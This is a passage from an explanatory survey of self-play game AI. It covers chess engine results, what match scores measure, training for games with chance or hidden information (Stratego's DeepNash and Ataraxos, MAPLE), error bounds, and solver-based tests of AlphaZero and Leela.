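Stockfish's network now also depends on self-play. For version 14, released in 2021, the Stockfish team trained the network on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated and billions that Stockfish had evaluated itself. For version 19, released in September 2026, the team used hundreds of billions of positions, all with scores from a strong Leela network. Stockfish thus learns to reproduce the evaluations of a program in AlphaZero's tradition with a much smaller and faster network.

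### The leading programs in 2025 and 2026

Programs that combine alpha-beta search with a small neural network now lead in chess. One of them, Stockfish, beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the 2025 TCEC final. In the 2026 final it beat Reckless, another alpha-beta program with an NNUE-style network, 59–41. That was its 19th title and 12th in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela missed the final for the first time since 2022. It also finished fifth, fifth and ninth in the three latest events of the Chess.com Computer Chess Championship, the other major series. Stockfish won all three.

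Leela is still close to Stockfish in direct matches. It scored half the points in their games in the 2026 qualifying division, though Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, rightly gives no weight to so few games. Stockfish beat Leela by only 12.5–11.5 in the final of the TCEC's knockout cup in November 2026.

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AlphaZero's success called into question the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently superior in chess. AlphaZero showed that MCTS could win with a good enough network, but alpha-beta programs regained the lead once they also used learned evaluations. Comparing Leela with Stockfish still doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because Leela runs a large network on graphics chips while Stockfish runs a small one on ordinary processors.

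Go has seen no such reversal, probably in part because it offers many more moves per position and programmers never found a fast evaluation that made alpha-beta search competitive. KataGo still combines self-play training with MCTS, and researchers commonly test new programs against it, even though specially trained opponents have beaten it.

### What match results measure

A match result depends on the opponent and can depend heavily on the starting positions. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues reported 12 matches of 100 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with each match starting from a different popular human opening. AlphaZero won every match, but by very different margins. From the French Defense it won 43 games and lost none, a lead of 160 Elo points. From one line of the Sicilian Defense it won 20 and lost 9, a lead of 38 points. As Black in that line, it won 3 games and lost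 7.

Draws also affect the rating, so two very different matches can produce the same Elo lead. If AlphaZero had drawn the six games it lost in the 2018 match, and so lost none, its lead would have risen only from 52 points to 54. Stockfish's win over Leela in the 2025 TCEC final also corresponds to a lead of 52 points, although only 43% of those games were draws. The TCEC's organizers choose unbalanced openings, which give one side an early advantage and lead to fewer draws.

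Even a precise Elo gap does not show how far a program is from optimal play. Take the earlier policy for the stones game, which plays perfectly except that it takes two stones when four are left. It plays a long match against an optimal policy, starting with 100 stones, and each side moves first in half the games. The optimal policy wins whenever it moves first. When the flawed policy moves first, the optimal policy eventually faces six stones, where it may take either one or two:

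| Optimal policy's move with six stones | Its score in the match | Its Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one | 50% | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 75% | 191 |
| Always takes two | 100% | unlimited |

In every row, the same flawed policy faces an opponent that plays perfectly. Only the last opponent leads it to make its mistake in every game where that is possible. Someone who saw only the first match would conclude that the flawed policy was as good as perfect play.

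Matches between strong chess programs can hide mistakes in the same way. If two programs misjudge a type of position in the same direction, neither may be able to exploit the other's error, and then neither loses rating points for it. This has become more likely since Stockfish's developers began training its network on Leela's evaluations, because the training can pass on Leela's mistakes along with its knowledge.

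## Games with chance or hidden information

Chess, shogi and Go involve no chance or hidden information. Adding chance alone changes little in AlphaZero's method, because each state still has a value, which is now an average over what may happen next. Hidden information changes much more, because when players cannot see the whole state, the value of a position depends on what each side believes, and the best policy may have to be random.

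A guessing game shows both effects. The hider puts a coin in one hand. The guesser either stops and scores 0.5, or goes on and names a hand, scoring 1 if the coin is there and −1 if it is not. The hider's score is the negative of the guesser's score.

Suppose the coin is in the left hand. If the hider chooses the left hand 80% of the time and the guesser knows it, guessing left scores 0.6 on average, which beats the 0.5 for stopping. The guesser therefore goes on, and this position is worth 1. If the hider uses both hands equally often, either guess scores 0 on average, so the guesser stops and the position is worth 0.5, even though the coin is in the same hand. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that the value of a decision under hidden information also depends on what the players did earlier and on what they would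 have done in situations that never arose.

The hider has to be unpredictable. A hider who always uses the same hand loses a full point every game to an opponent who has noticed, while one who picks the hand by tossing a coin loses only half a point on average. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most, so it would always use the same hand.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Self-play can also fail to converge. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and in each round switches to the best response to its latest policy. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Each version wins every game against the one before, so a test against the previous version would seem to show perfect progress.

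The average of these policies does approach a fixed policy, which plays each move a third of the time. No opponent can gain anything against that mixture. When both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero. With three or more players, or when the players' scores do not sum to zero, an equilibrium gives no such guarantee.

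Averaging this simple cycle finds the equilibrium only because the three moves are symmetrical. If a win with rock counts double, the learner still follows the same cycle, and its average strategy plays each move a third of the time. But the equilibrium is now one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors, and an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of 1/3 of a point per game against the learner's average strategy.

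Fictitious play corrects this. In each round, the learner picks the best response to the average of all its past policies instead of the latest one. The table shows an example in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the learner starts with rock and keeps its current move when two moves are equally good.

| Rounds so far | Latest run of moves | Average: rock, paper, scissors | Best response's gain per game |
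|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock, once | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | paper, 3 times | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | scissors, 6 times | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.3 |
| 19 | rock, 9 times | 0.53, 0.16, 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 31 | paper, 12 times | 0.32, 0.48, 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 976 | paper, 75 times | 0.33, 0.36, 0.31 | 0.027 |

The learner cycles forever, in longer and longer runs. Only its average play converges, and it does so slowly. Playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the remaining gain to about a tenth.

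George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The proof assumes exact best responses, which a neural network only approximates. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that the averages can cycle instead of converging in games that are not zero-sum.

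### Why cycles matter less among strong players

Self-play would be a poor training method if every game behaved like rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues proposed an explanation for why it often works. They argue that many games people enjoy are "games of skill", in which policies differ in both strength and style. There are many styles among middling players, some of which beat each other in cycles, but few among the strongest players, because most styles have a flaw that strong opponents punish. A plot with strength as height and the variety of cycles as width therefore looks like a spinning top.

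"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" sorts policies for games including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II into layers of strength. It finds an equilibrium among the policies, removes the policies used in that equilibrium as one layer, and repeats the process with the rest. The middle layers typically contain the most policies. Rock-paper-scissors has only one layer, so there is no stronger layer for a policy to reach.

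In a game of skill, many strategies at intermediate skill levels beat one another in cycles. A learner can get past these levels if it trains against enough different opponents to cover the cycles, which is a reason to keep old versions as opponents. But this pattern was inferred from samples of policies, and a program can be stronger than every human and still be well short of optimal play.

### Damping the cycle

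Fictitious play is awkward with neural networks because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their policies. A program has to store many old networks or train another one to imitate their mixture. It would be simpler if the latest policy converged without averaging.

Regularization can achieve this. Suppose the learner takes smaller steps and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy that plays every move equally often. One such update is

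new(a) ∝ [ old(a) · e^(η·Q(a)) ]^(1/(1 + ηα))

where Q(a) is the expected score of move a against the current policy, η is the step size and α is the weight of the penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, when the policy is already close to one third each, every round multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by

√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + ηα)

With a step size of 0.3 and no penalty, the distance grows by 1.5% per round, so the policy spirals outwards. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.1 makes the distance shrink by 1.5% per round instead. With the same penalty but a step size of 1, the distance grows by 5% per round. The step size therefore has to be chosen to match the penalty, and Sokota and colleagues based their training method on this relationship.

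The penalty also pulls the policy towards the reference. This does no harm in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the reference, playing each move a third of the time, happens to be the equilibrium. When rock counts double, the policy settles somewhere between the equilibrium and the reference. To reach the equilibrium, training must therefore either move the reference or weaken the penalty over time. The two best-known Stratego programs differ in which they do.

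### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and then take turns moving one. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and normally the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

Earlier programs had mastered poker using methods that account for every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. DeepMind (2022) also noted that Stratego games often last hundreds of moves, which makes it hard to tell how much any one move contributed to the result.

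DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by Regularized Nash Dynamics, which Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* describes as a search for a Nash equilibrium. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Stratego Master*, DeepNash earned rewards for capturing pieces, for winning, and for staying close to a reference policy. After a fixed number of training steps, the researchers replaced the reference with the latest policy, and they repeated the process until the reference stopped changing. DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% against people on the website Gravon, where it ranked third in April 2022.

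Sokota and colleagues give good reasons to discount the second figure. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. The losses included most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

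### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

Sokota and colleagues' program Ataraxos was the first to beat the best human players at Stratego. Like AlphaZero, it combines self-play, a network that outputs move priors and a value, and search during play, but it does not search during training. Instead, both sides sample their moves directly from the network, and the updates make moves more likely if they led to better results than expected.

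One network sets up the starting position, placing the pieces one at a time, and a second network moves them. Both learn from the results of the same games.

Ataraxos starts training with a strong penalty and large updates, then gradually reduces both. The reference policy for moves stays fixed. It picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Weakening it too fast brought quick gains at first, but the policy then lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

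Training the move network only on moves whose results differed greatly from expectations made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and improved the final strength. Ending training games in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the 200 allowed by the match rules, also helped. This may be because it discouraged aimless play.

After this training, Sokota and colleagues trained a belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play makes this easy because the simulator stores the identity of every piece in every position. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. For example, a player has only one flag, so predicting it on one square rules it out on the others.

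### How Ataraxos searches

Before each move in the match, Ataraxos did the following:

1. Use the belief network to draw possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, play on from those arrangements for up to 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. Average the network's values for the positions reached, which gives an estimate Q(a) for each candidate.
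4. Adjust the move probabilities in favor of moves with high estimates, and draw the move to play from the result.

The adjusted policy y is the one that maximizes

Σ y(a) · Q(a) − 0.02 · KL(y, network) − 0.002 · KL(y, reference)

where KL is the divergence that also appears in the analysis of AlphaZero's search, with its arguments in the opposite order. If two moves start out equally likely and their estimates differ by 0.02, the better one gets 71% of the probability. With a difference of 0.1 it gets 99%. The policy thus stays random between moves that are nearly equal and becomes almost certain when one is clearly better.

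Sokota and colleagues measured what each part contributes:

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Search used in the match | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Same search, with hidden pieces drawn as if the opponent played at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Same search, without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

Without the penalty, as the last row shows, the search plays nearly a best response to the program's own move network, which is the same mistake the rock-paper-scissors learner makes. It exploits quirks of that network that other opponents do not share, and is 362 points weaker than playing without search. The learned beliefs seem to add about 70 points, although the margins of error for the ratings with and without them overlap slightly.

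Training took a week on 16 H100 graphics chips and used 163 million games, nearly four times as many as AlphaZero played in chess. Training the belief network took another four days on four chips. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost below $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, which played about 5.5 billion games. Much of the saving came from a simulator that runs on the graphics chips and handles millions of moves per second.

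### The match against Pim Niemeijer

The AI Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The Ataraxos project has published every game, and *Nature* published the research in September 2026, as Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

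Niemeijer had the advantage of knowing that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He also earned $100 for each win. If the games had been independent, two equal players would produce a result at least this lopsided in Ataraxos's favor less than once in 3,800 matches. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer was learning, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

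This is stronger evidence than an ordinary match between two fixed programs, since one side was trying to exploit the other. It still doesn't measure exploitability, because Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to find weaknesses, while a program trained only to beat Ataraxos could look for them in millions. DeepNash and Ataraxos never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer runs.

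The method also worked in other games. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer lost to the network without search, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He then lost to the version with search, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws, although he had already had 50 games to study a very similar opponent. Ataraxos also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

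*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that well-tuned general methods are enough. Across more than 7,000 training runs, algorithms based on fictitious play and other game-theoretic schemes did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, which adjust the network directly towards moves that did better than expected. Several members of the Ataraxos team took part in that study, so the two results are not fully independent.

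### MAPLE and the single search tree

One way to keep AlphaZero's tree search is to draw several possible full states, run an ordinary search on each, and average the results. AlphaZe**, an earlier adaptation of AlphaZero, works this way. This method fails in the guessing game. Each search treats the coin's location as known, so going on and naming the correct hand scores 1 whether the coin is in the left hand or the right. Going on therefore scores higher than stopping in every search, although a guesser who cannot see the coin will score 0 on average and should have stopped for 0.5. This error is called strategy fusion, because the search combines plans that the player could follow only by knowing the hidden state.

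*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by using one tree for all the sampled states. Each simulation chooses a path as AlphaZero would, then plays the same moves in every sampled state and drops any state where one of them is illegal. The network evaluates the remaining states, and the search stores their average values and priors. In the guessing game, "name the left hand" now scores 1 in one state and −1 in the other, so its average is the correct 0.

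MAPLE also chooses its states more carefully. It draws 50 candidate states that fit what the player has seen, then uses a small extra network to pick the five that look most plausible. This network is trained during self-play, when the true state is available for comparison.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Phantom Go and 11×11 Dark Hex, in which players cannot see the opponent's stones and find some of them by trying illegal moves. Each program trained on 200,000 games with 16 simulations per move and then played the same pool of opponents.

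| Program | Phantom Go: Elo rating and win rate | Dark Hex: Elo rating and win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe** (separate trees) | 1063, 59.0% | 1130, 67.9% |
| One tree, states drawn at random | 1209, 76.9% | 1076, 60.8% |
| MAPLE (one tree, selected states) | 1354, 88.5% | 1266, 82.2% |

MAPLE gained 291 Elo points over AlphaZe** in Phantom Go and 136 in Dark Hex. In Dark Hex, however, the single tree alone was slightly worse than separate trees, and the whole gain depended on choosing better states. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the larger board allows far more possible states. All the opponents were saved versions of the same three programs, so the ratings measure only their relative strength. MAPLE also does little to fix a second problem with sampling states, which is that the search ignores what the opponent knows.

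Search designed for hidden information from the start has achieved more in some games. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

### Chance without an opponent

Hidden information is much easier to handle when no opponent can exploit it. In the card game Slay the Spire, a single player builds a deck and fights a series of enemies that follow fixed rules. The order of the draw pile is hidden but random, so shuffling the cards in advance is equivalent to drawing each one at random when needed. The player therefore faces only chance, and at least one optimal policy never randomizes.

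The tree search needs another kind of branch for outcomes determined by chance rather than by a player. At these branches, the search draws outcomes with their true probabilities and averages the results. The simulator must also reshuffle the unseen cards in each simulation. If it copies the real draw pile, the search will plan using cards that the player cannot know about, and its results will be far better than the player could achieve without that information.

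Players have begun to build such programs at home. According to its author, a Slay the Spire program called Amber Eye won 90 of 100 runs after a month of training on one desktop computer. If the runs were independent, its true win rate for the settings it played is probably between about 83% and 94%.

*sts-rl-agent*, a different program for the same game, was tested in a more modest experiment. It uses tree search to play the fights and a small network to make every other decision, such as which path to take and which cards to add. On 50 runs that the network had not trained on, at the lowest difficulty, it reportedly won 14% and reached floor 42.5 on average. With hand-written rules in place of the network, the same search won 6% and reached floor 31.2. The difference in wins, seven runs against three, could easily be luck. The average floor is better evidence that the network learned something,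 because it uses information from every run.

### What to change for each kind of game

| Kind of game | Changes to AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Two players, chance, everything visible (backgammon) | Add random branches to the tree and average over them. Play more test games, because luck hides differences in strength. |
| One player, chance and unseen cards (Slay the Spire) | Do the same, and redraw the unseen cards in every simulation. Test on shuffles that did not occur in training. |
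| Two players, zero-sum, few possible hands (Texas hold'em) | Use a poker-style solver that reasons over every possible hand. |
| Two players, zero-sum, a great deal hidden (Stratego) | Draw moves at random from the policy in matches as well as in training. Match the step size to the penalty, and reduce both over time. Sample hidden states from a learned belief, and limit how far the search can move from the network's policy. |
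| Cooperative and team games (Hanabi, dou dizhu) | The same training can work, but an equilibrium no longer guarantees a minimum score. Test with unfamiliar partners, because copies of one program can develop conventions that nobody else understands. |

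## Checking a learned policy against known perfect play

When both players can see the full game state and a solver for the game exists, we can check a program's moves one by one instead of inferring its quality from match results. Knowing how errors in the program's value estimates lead to bad moves helps us interpret these checks.

### From value errors to bad moves

Suppose a program estimates the value of every position to within e and always plays the move that looks best one step ahead. Let q(a) be the true score of move a, which is its reward minus the opponent's optimal value afterwards, and let q̂(a) be the program's estimate. The rules give the reward exactly, so q̂(a) is within e of q(a). If the program plays a when b is the best move, then

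q(a) ≥ q̂(a) − e ≥ q̂(b) − e ≥ q(b) − 2e

The middle step holds because the program rated a highest. The move therefore loses at most 2e. The opponent's replies can't add to this loss, because the optimal value is already defined against the best reply. So a program that makes n moves in a game loses at most 2en in total.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tighten an earlier guarantee of this kind, which they credit to Dimitri Bertsekas. The usual version covers a single decision-maker with discount factor γ and limits the total loss to 2γe/(1 − γ), where e is the value error. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198e.

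In chess or Connect Four the result is much stronger, because a mistake lowers the player's score by at least one point. If e is below one half, 2e is below 1, so the program never makes a move that changes the outcome, however long the game lasts. In Hex, which has no draws, a mistake lowers the score by two points, so any error below 1 is small enough, and the network only has to get the sign of the value right.

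A program can make only moves that preserve a win and still never win. With king and rook against king, most moves keep the win, and a program that values them all at exactly 1 has no reason to choose one that makes progress. It can move its rook back and forth until the opponent claims a draw under the fifty-move rule. This cannot happen in Connect Four or Hex, because every move fills a cell and the game must end. In chess, if the state includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, a program that always preserves the win will eventually win, but its values have to be right for every count.

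Discounting rewards faster wins but requires more accurate values. With γ = 0.99, a win in 10 steps is worth 0.904 and a win in 12 steps is worth 0.886. For the program to tell them apart reliably, its value errors must be below 0.009 instead of 0.5.

### Average error and coverage

The condition is hard to meet because it must hold at every state, whereas training minimizes an average error. That average is an unreliable guide to how well a network plays. A network that is off by 0.4 in every position has an average error of 0.4 but plays perfectly. A network with a low average error can still lose from winning positions, as does the stones policy that errs only with four stones left and so has low average regret.

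Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, shows what else is needed to draw conclusions from an average. In the simplest form of the argument, μ(s) is the share of position s in the training data and d(s) is its share in the games that matter. If d(s) is at most C times μ(s) for every position, then

Σ d(s) · |error(s)| ≤ C · Σ μ(s) · |error(s)|

The average error in matches is at most C times the average error in training. C depends on coverage, and is larger when the training data underrepresent positions that arise in matches. Suppose one type of endgame makes up a thousandth of the training data but a fifth of the positions in matches. C is then at least 200, so with an average training error of 0.02, the upper bound on the average error in matches is at least 4. This bound is uninformative because no error can exceed 2.

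Covering only the positions the program itself reaches isn't enough, because to choose well it also needs accurate values for the moves it rejects, including the best ones. Jamieson, in a course on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, therefore requires a single C to hold for every policy, and notes that the proof uses the positions visited by both the optimal policy and the learned one.

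Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, carried error bounds over from single-agent problems to two-player games. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, then did the same for average errors. They measure how much the learned policy loses against the best possible opponent, so their result is a bound on exploitability. If every round of training produces values within ε and moves within ε′ of the best, exploitability in the long run is at most

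(2γε + ε′) / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and perfect move choices, the bound is 19.8, which is useless when scores range from −1 to 1. The version for average errors also includes a coverage coefficient, which must account for anything either player might do.

That coefficient is enormous in board games. Two cooperating players can reach any legal position from the opening with certainty, so C must be at least 1/μ(s) for every position s. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, with between 0 and 42 discs on the board. At least one of these 43 disc counts must have more than 100 billion positions, so C exceeds 100 billion. Munos also warns that the coefficient can grow with the number of states when each move has only one possible outcome. A builder therefore can't use these theorems to certify a chess or Go program, but they are a reason to check whether the training data include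 the kinds of positions the program will face.

### What a solver can measure

With a solver, one can measure the errors directly. Boige and colleagues use three main tests:

| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | The average distance between the network's values and the true ones on a fixed set of positions | It penalizes a constant error that doesn't affect play |
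| Regret | The average optimal value lost by the program's move on those positions | It depends heavily on which positions are in the set |
| Error rate against the solver | The share of full games in which the program does worse than the true value of the opening | It covers only the positions that arise against that solver |

The third test is the strictest, because one mistake can spoil a whole game. In Connect Four, a blunder rate also counts moves that turn a certain win directly into a certain loss.

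The choice of positions matters because random play ends quickly and produces mostly early positions. For Connect Four, Boige and colleagues therefore balanced 1,500 randomly reached positions by the number of moves already played and the number remaining. They collected another 1,500 positions, closer to those in real play, from games in which the solver played itself with occasional random moves. Their Hex set has 445 positions, all from random play.

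The difficulty of the test also depends on the solver. The Connect Four solver computes how long each win or loss takes, so it delays a loss as long as possible. The Hex solver computes only who wins, so it plays arbitrarily in lost positions and is easier to beat. A program can't make an error from an opening that is already lost. In Hex one side is always lost, so a program that plays each opening from both sides can't have an error rate above 50%.

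### Is tree search needed for learning?

Boige and colleagues used these tests to compare AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, a simpler method that uses no tree search and whose network has no policy output. At each position in a self-play game, approximate value iteration estimates the values of the positions one move ahead and trains its network to give the current position the best of those values. It usually plays the move with the best estimate, but picks a random move 30% of the time to explore.

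There was good reason to expect this to fail, because the network learns from its own estimates, trains on positions reached partly by random moves, and changes its values for other positions when it updates one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this combination the "deadly triad", and it can make the values diverge.

In the experiments on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, both methods used the same basic network, amount of training data and number of updates (2.4 million). AlphaZero ran with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 simulations per move, with five training runs for each setting. None of the simpler method's 20 runs diverged.

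The simpler method's value error was lower than AlphaZero's in both Connect Four and Hex at every search budget, and the gap grew during training. In Connect Four, its regret and error rate were close to those of the strongest AlphaZero versions. In Hex, both were lower than those of every AlphaZero version. Boige and colleagues also played the two methods against each other, with AlphaZero using 512 simulations per move. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simpler method scored −0.09 in Connect Four, slightly less than half the points, and 0.38 in Hex, where it won 69% of the games. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

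The two methods have different training targets, which probably explains part of the difference in value error. AlphaZero's values reflect the mistakes that both sides make in its training games. In the simpler method, random moves affect which positions the program sees, but the program always computes the target from the move it rates highest. Comparing both with optimal values therefore favors the simpler method. The results for regret and for play against the solver are harder to explain this way.

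Boige and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that alternating turns kept the values from diverging. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to give too high a value. In a single-player problem, these errors build up from step to step. In a two-player game, an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier, so the errors may partly cancel.

Search remained useful for choosing moves. When AlphaZero kept its own priors but searched with the other method's values, it made fewer errors against the solver at every budget in both games. The same pattern appeared in Othello and 9×9 Go, where the opponent was MiniZero, an open implementation of AlphaZero, with 200 simulations per move. The simpler method improved steadily over five runs in each game, but without search it stayed weaker than MiniZero. Its values nevertheless made MiniZero stronger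 when they replaced MiniZero's own in the same search. (This combination runs two networks, so it is a test of the values and not a practical program.)

These results suggest that a program can learn accurate values without tree search, at least in small games, but still benefits from search when it plays. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, also learned without search and used it during play. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Board Games*, also propose a way to learn board games without search, because AlphaZero's computing demands make its results hard to reproduce.

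Boige and colleagues do not conclude that tree search is unnecessary. They have no results for chess or full-board Go, and their exact comparisons cover only Connect Four, Hex and artificial games. Their AlphaZero used a small network that needed little computation and lacked the convolutional layers usual in board games. But an independently developed AlphaZero program for Connect Four that had these layers performed about as well as their best version, so their baseline was not unusually weak.

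### Nim, Chomp and the limits of self-play

Some games with very simple rules are hard for AlphaZero. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing when every column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the rows are 011, 101 and 110, and every column has two ones, so the player to move is losing. Removing a single stone from any heap gives the next player a winning position.

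The parity of a string of binary digits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is difficult for a neural network to learn from examples because changing one digit reverses the answer, and seeing only some of the digits gives no hint of it. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that AlphaZero-style training had difficulty with Nim and related games. They attribute this to parity and to noisy labels, which are final scores that are wrong for a position because a player blundered later in the game.

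Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, looked for the same weakness in Chomp and Connect Four. Chomp starts with a rectangular grid. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and the player who takes the top left corner loses. The first player can always win from a full board with more than one square.

On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. AlphaZero found this strategy on both the 9×9 and 10×10 boards, and played it without a mistake in the games that Kong and colleagues print.

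On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where this strategy doesn't work, AlphaZero gave up a winning position on its first move in all 60 test games on each board. It did not help to give the network the last three positions instead of one, a remedy that had been proposed for Nim. Kong and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that pushed the network's priors towards the solver's best moves, but left the search and the value targets unchanged.

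| Game | Training | Moves that match the solver's | Test games with no mismatch | Random positions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With the solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With the solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
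| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With the solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The solver's moves helped in every case, most of all in Chomp, which shows that the network could represent much better play than self-play had taught it. But the program that played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 board still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Its own games rarely led to such positions, so poor coverage may explain the errors. The remedy also requires a solver, and anyone who has one doesn't need the program to play well, so the remedy is mainly useful for diagnosis.

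The Connect Four figures understate how well AlphaZero played, because the solver always picks the fastest win or the slowest loss, and a move that wins more slowly counts as a mismatch. In one game that Kong and colleagues print move by move, AlphaZero departed from the solver's choice eight times. Three of those moves did not change the outcome, but five did, including the first move of the game, which turned a win into a loss.

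Kong and colleagues also found noisy labels. In the Connect Four games played without the solver's help, the player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them, or 14%. If the player lost from all the others, the average label for a lost position would be −0.71 instead of −1. Errors of that size would not affect play if they were evenly spread, but they are probably concentrated in positions where neither side finds the refutation.

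AlphaZero may still be able to learn these games, since each Chomp program trained on only 7,000 games and each Connect Four program on 14,000. A program that still opens Connect Four with a losing move may just need more training. Kong and colleagues call weak training signals a plausible explanation but acknowledge that they have not isolated the cause, because they did not vary the search budget or the network.

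### Leela and the endgame tablebases

Chess is unsolved, but tablebases give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the outcome, so slow wins were acceptable. They compared an early network, saved after 60 updates, with a strong one from the same training run. The table combines their results for six types of four-piece endgame, covering about 20.6 million positions.

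| Network | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The strong network with search made a mistake in about one position in 29,000, and made none in the three-piece endgames. Training and search both greatly reduced mistakes, and the strong network without search made fewer than the early network with 400 simulations.

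The remaining mistakes were more frequent in less common kinds of positions. With queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the strong network without search made a mistake in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the won positions. It also made more errors in that endgame at depths (the number of moves to mate under best play) that few positions had. Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind of position occurred in Leela's training games, but the pattern is consistent with networks being less accurate on kinds of positions that are rare in training.

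Search occasionally replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, the network gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher prior than a king move that only draws, but it overestimated the position after the king move. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations therefore chose the king move. After about 2,200 simulations the search was deep enough to find the win, and from 2,700 it chose the pawn move. In another position, where the network was already wrong before the search, it took about 12,000 simulations to find the right move.

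Haque and colleagues do not determine how often Leela would keep a winning position but fail to win within fifty moves. Leela's developers have added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, which could help the program make progress toward a win.

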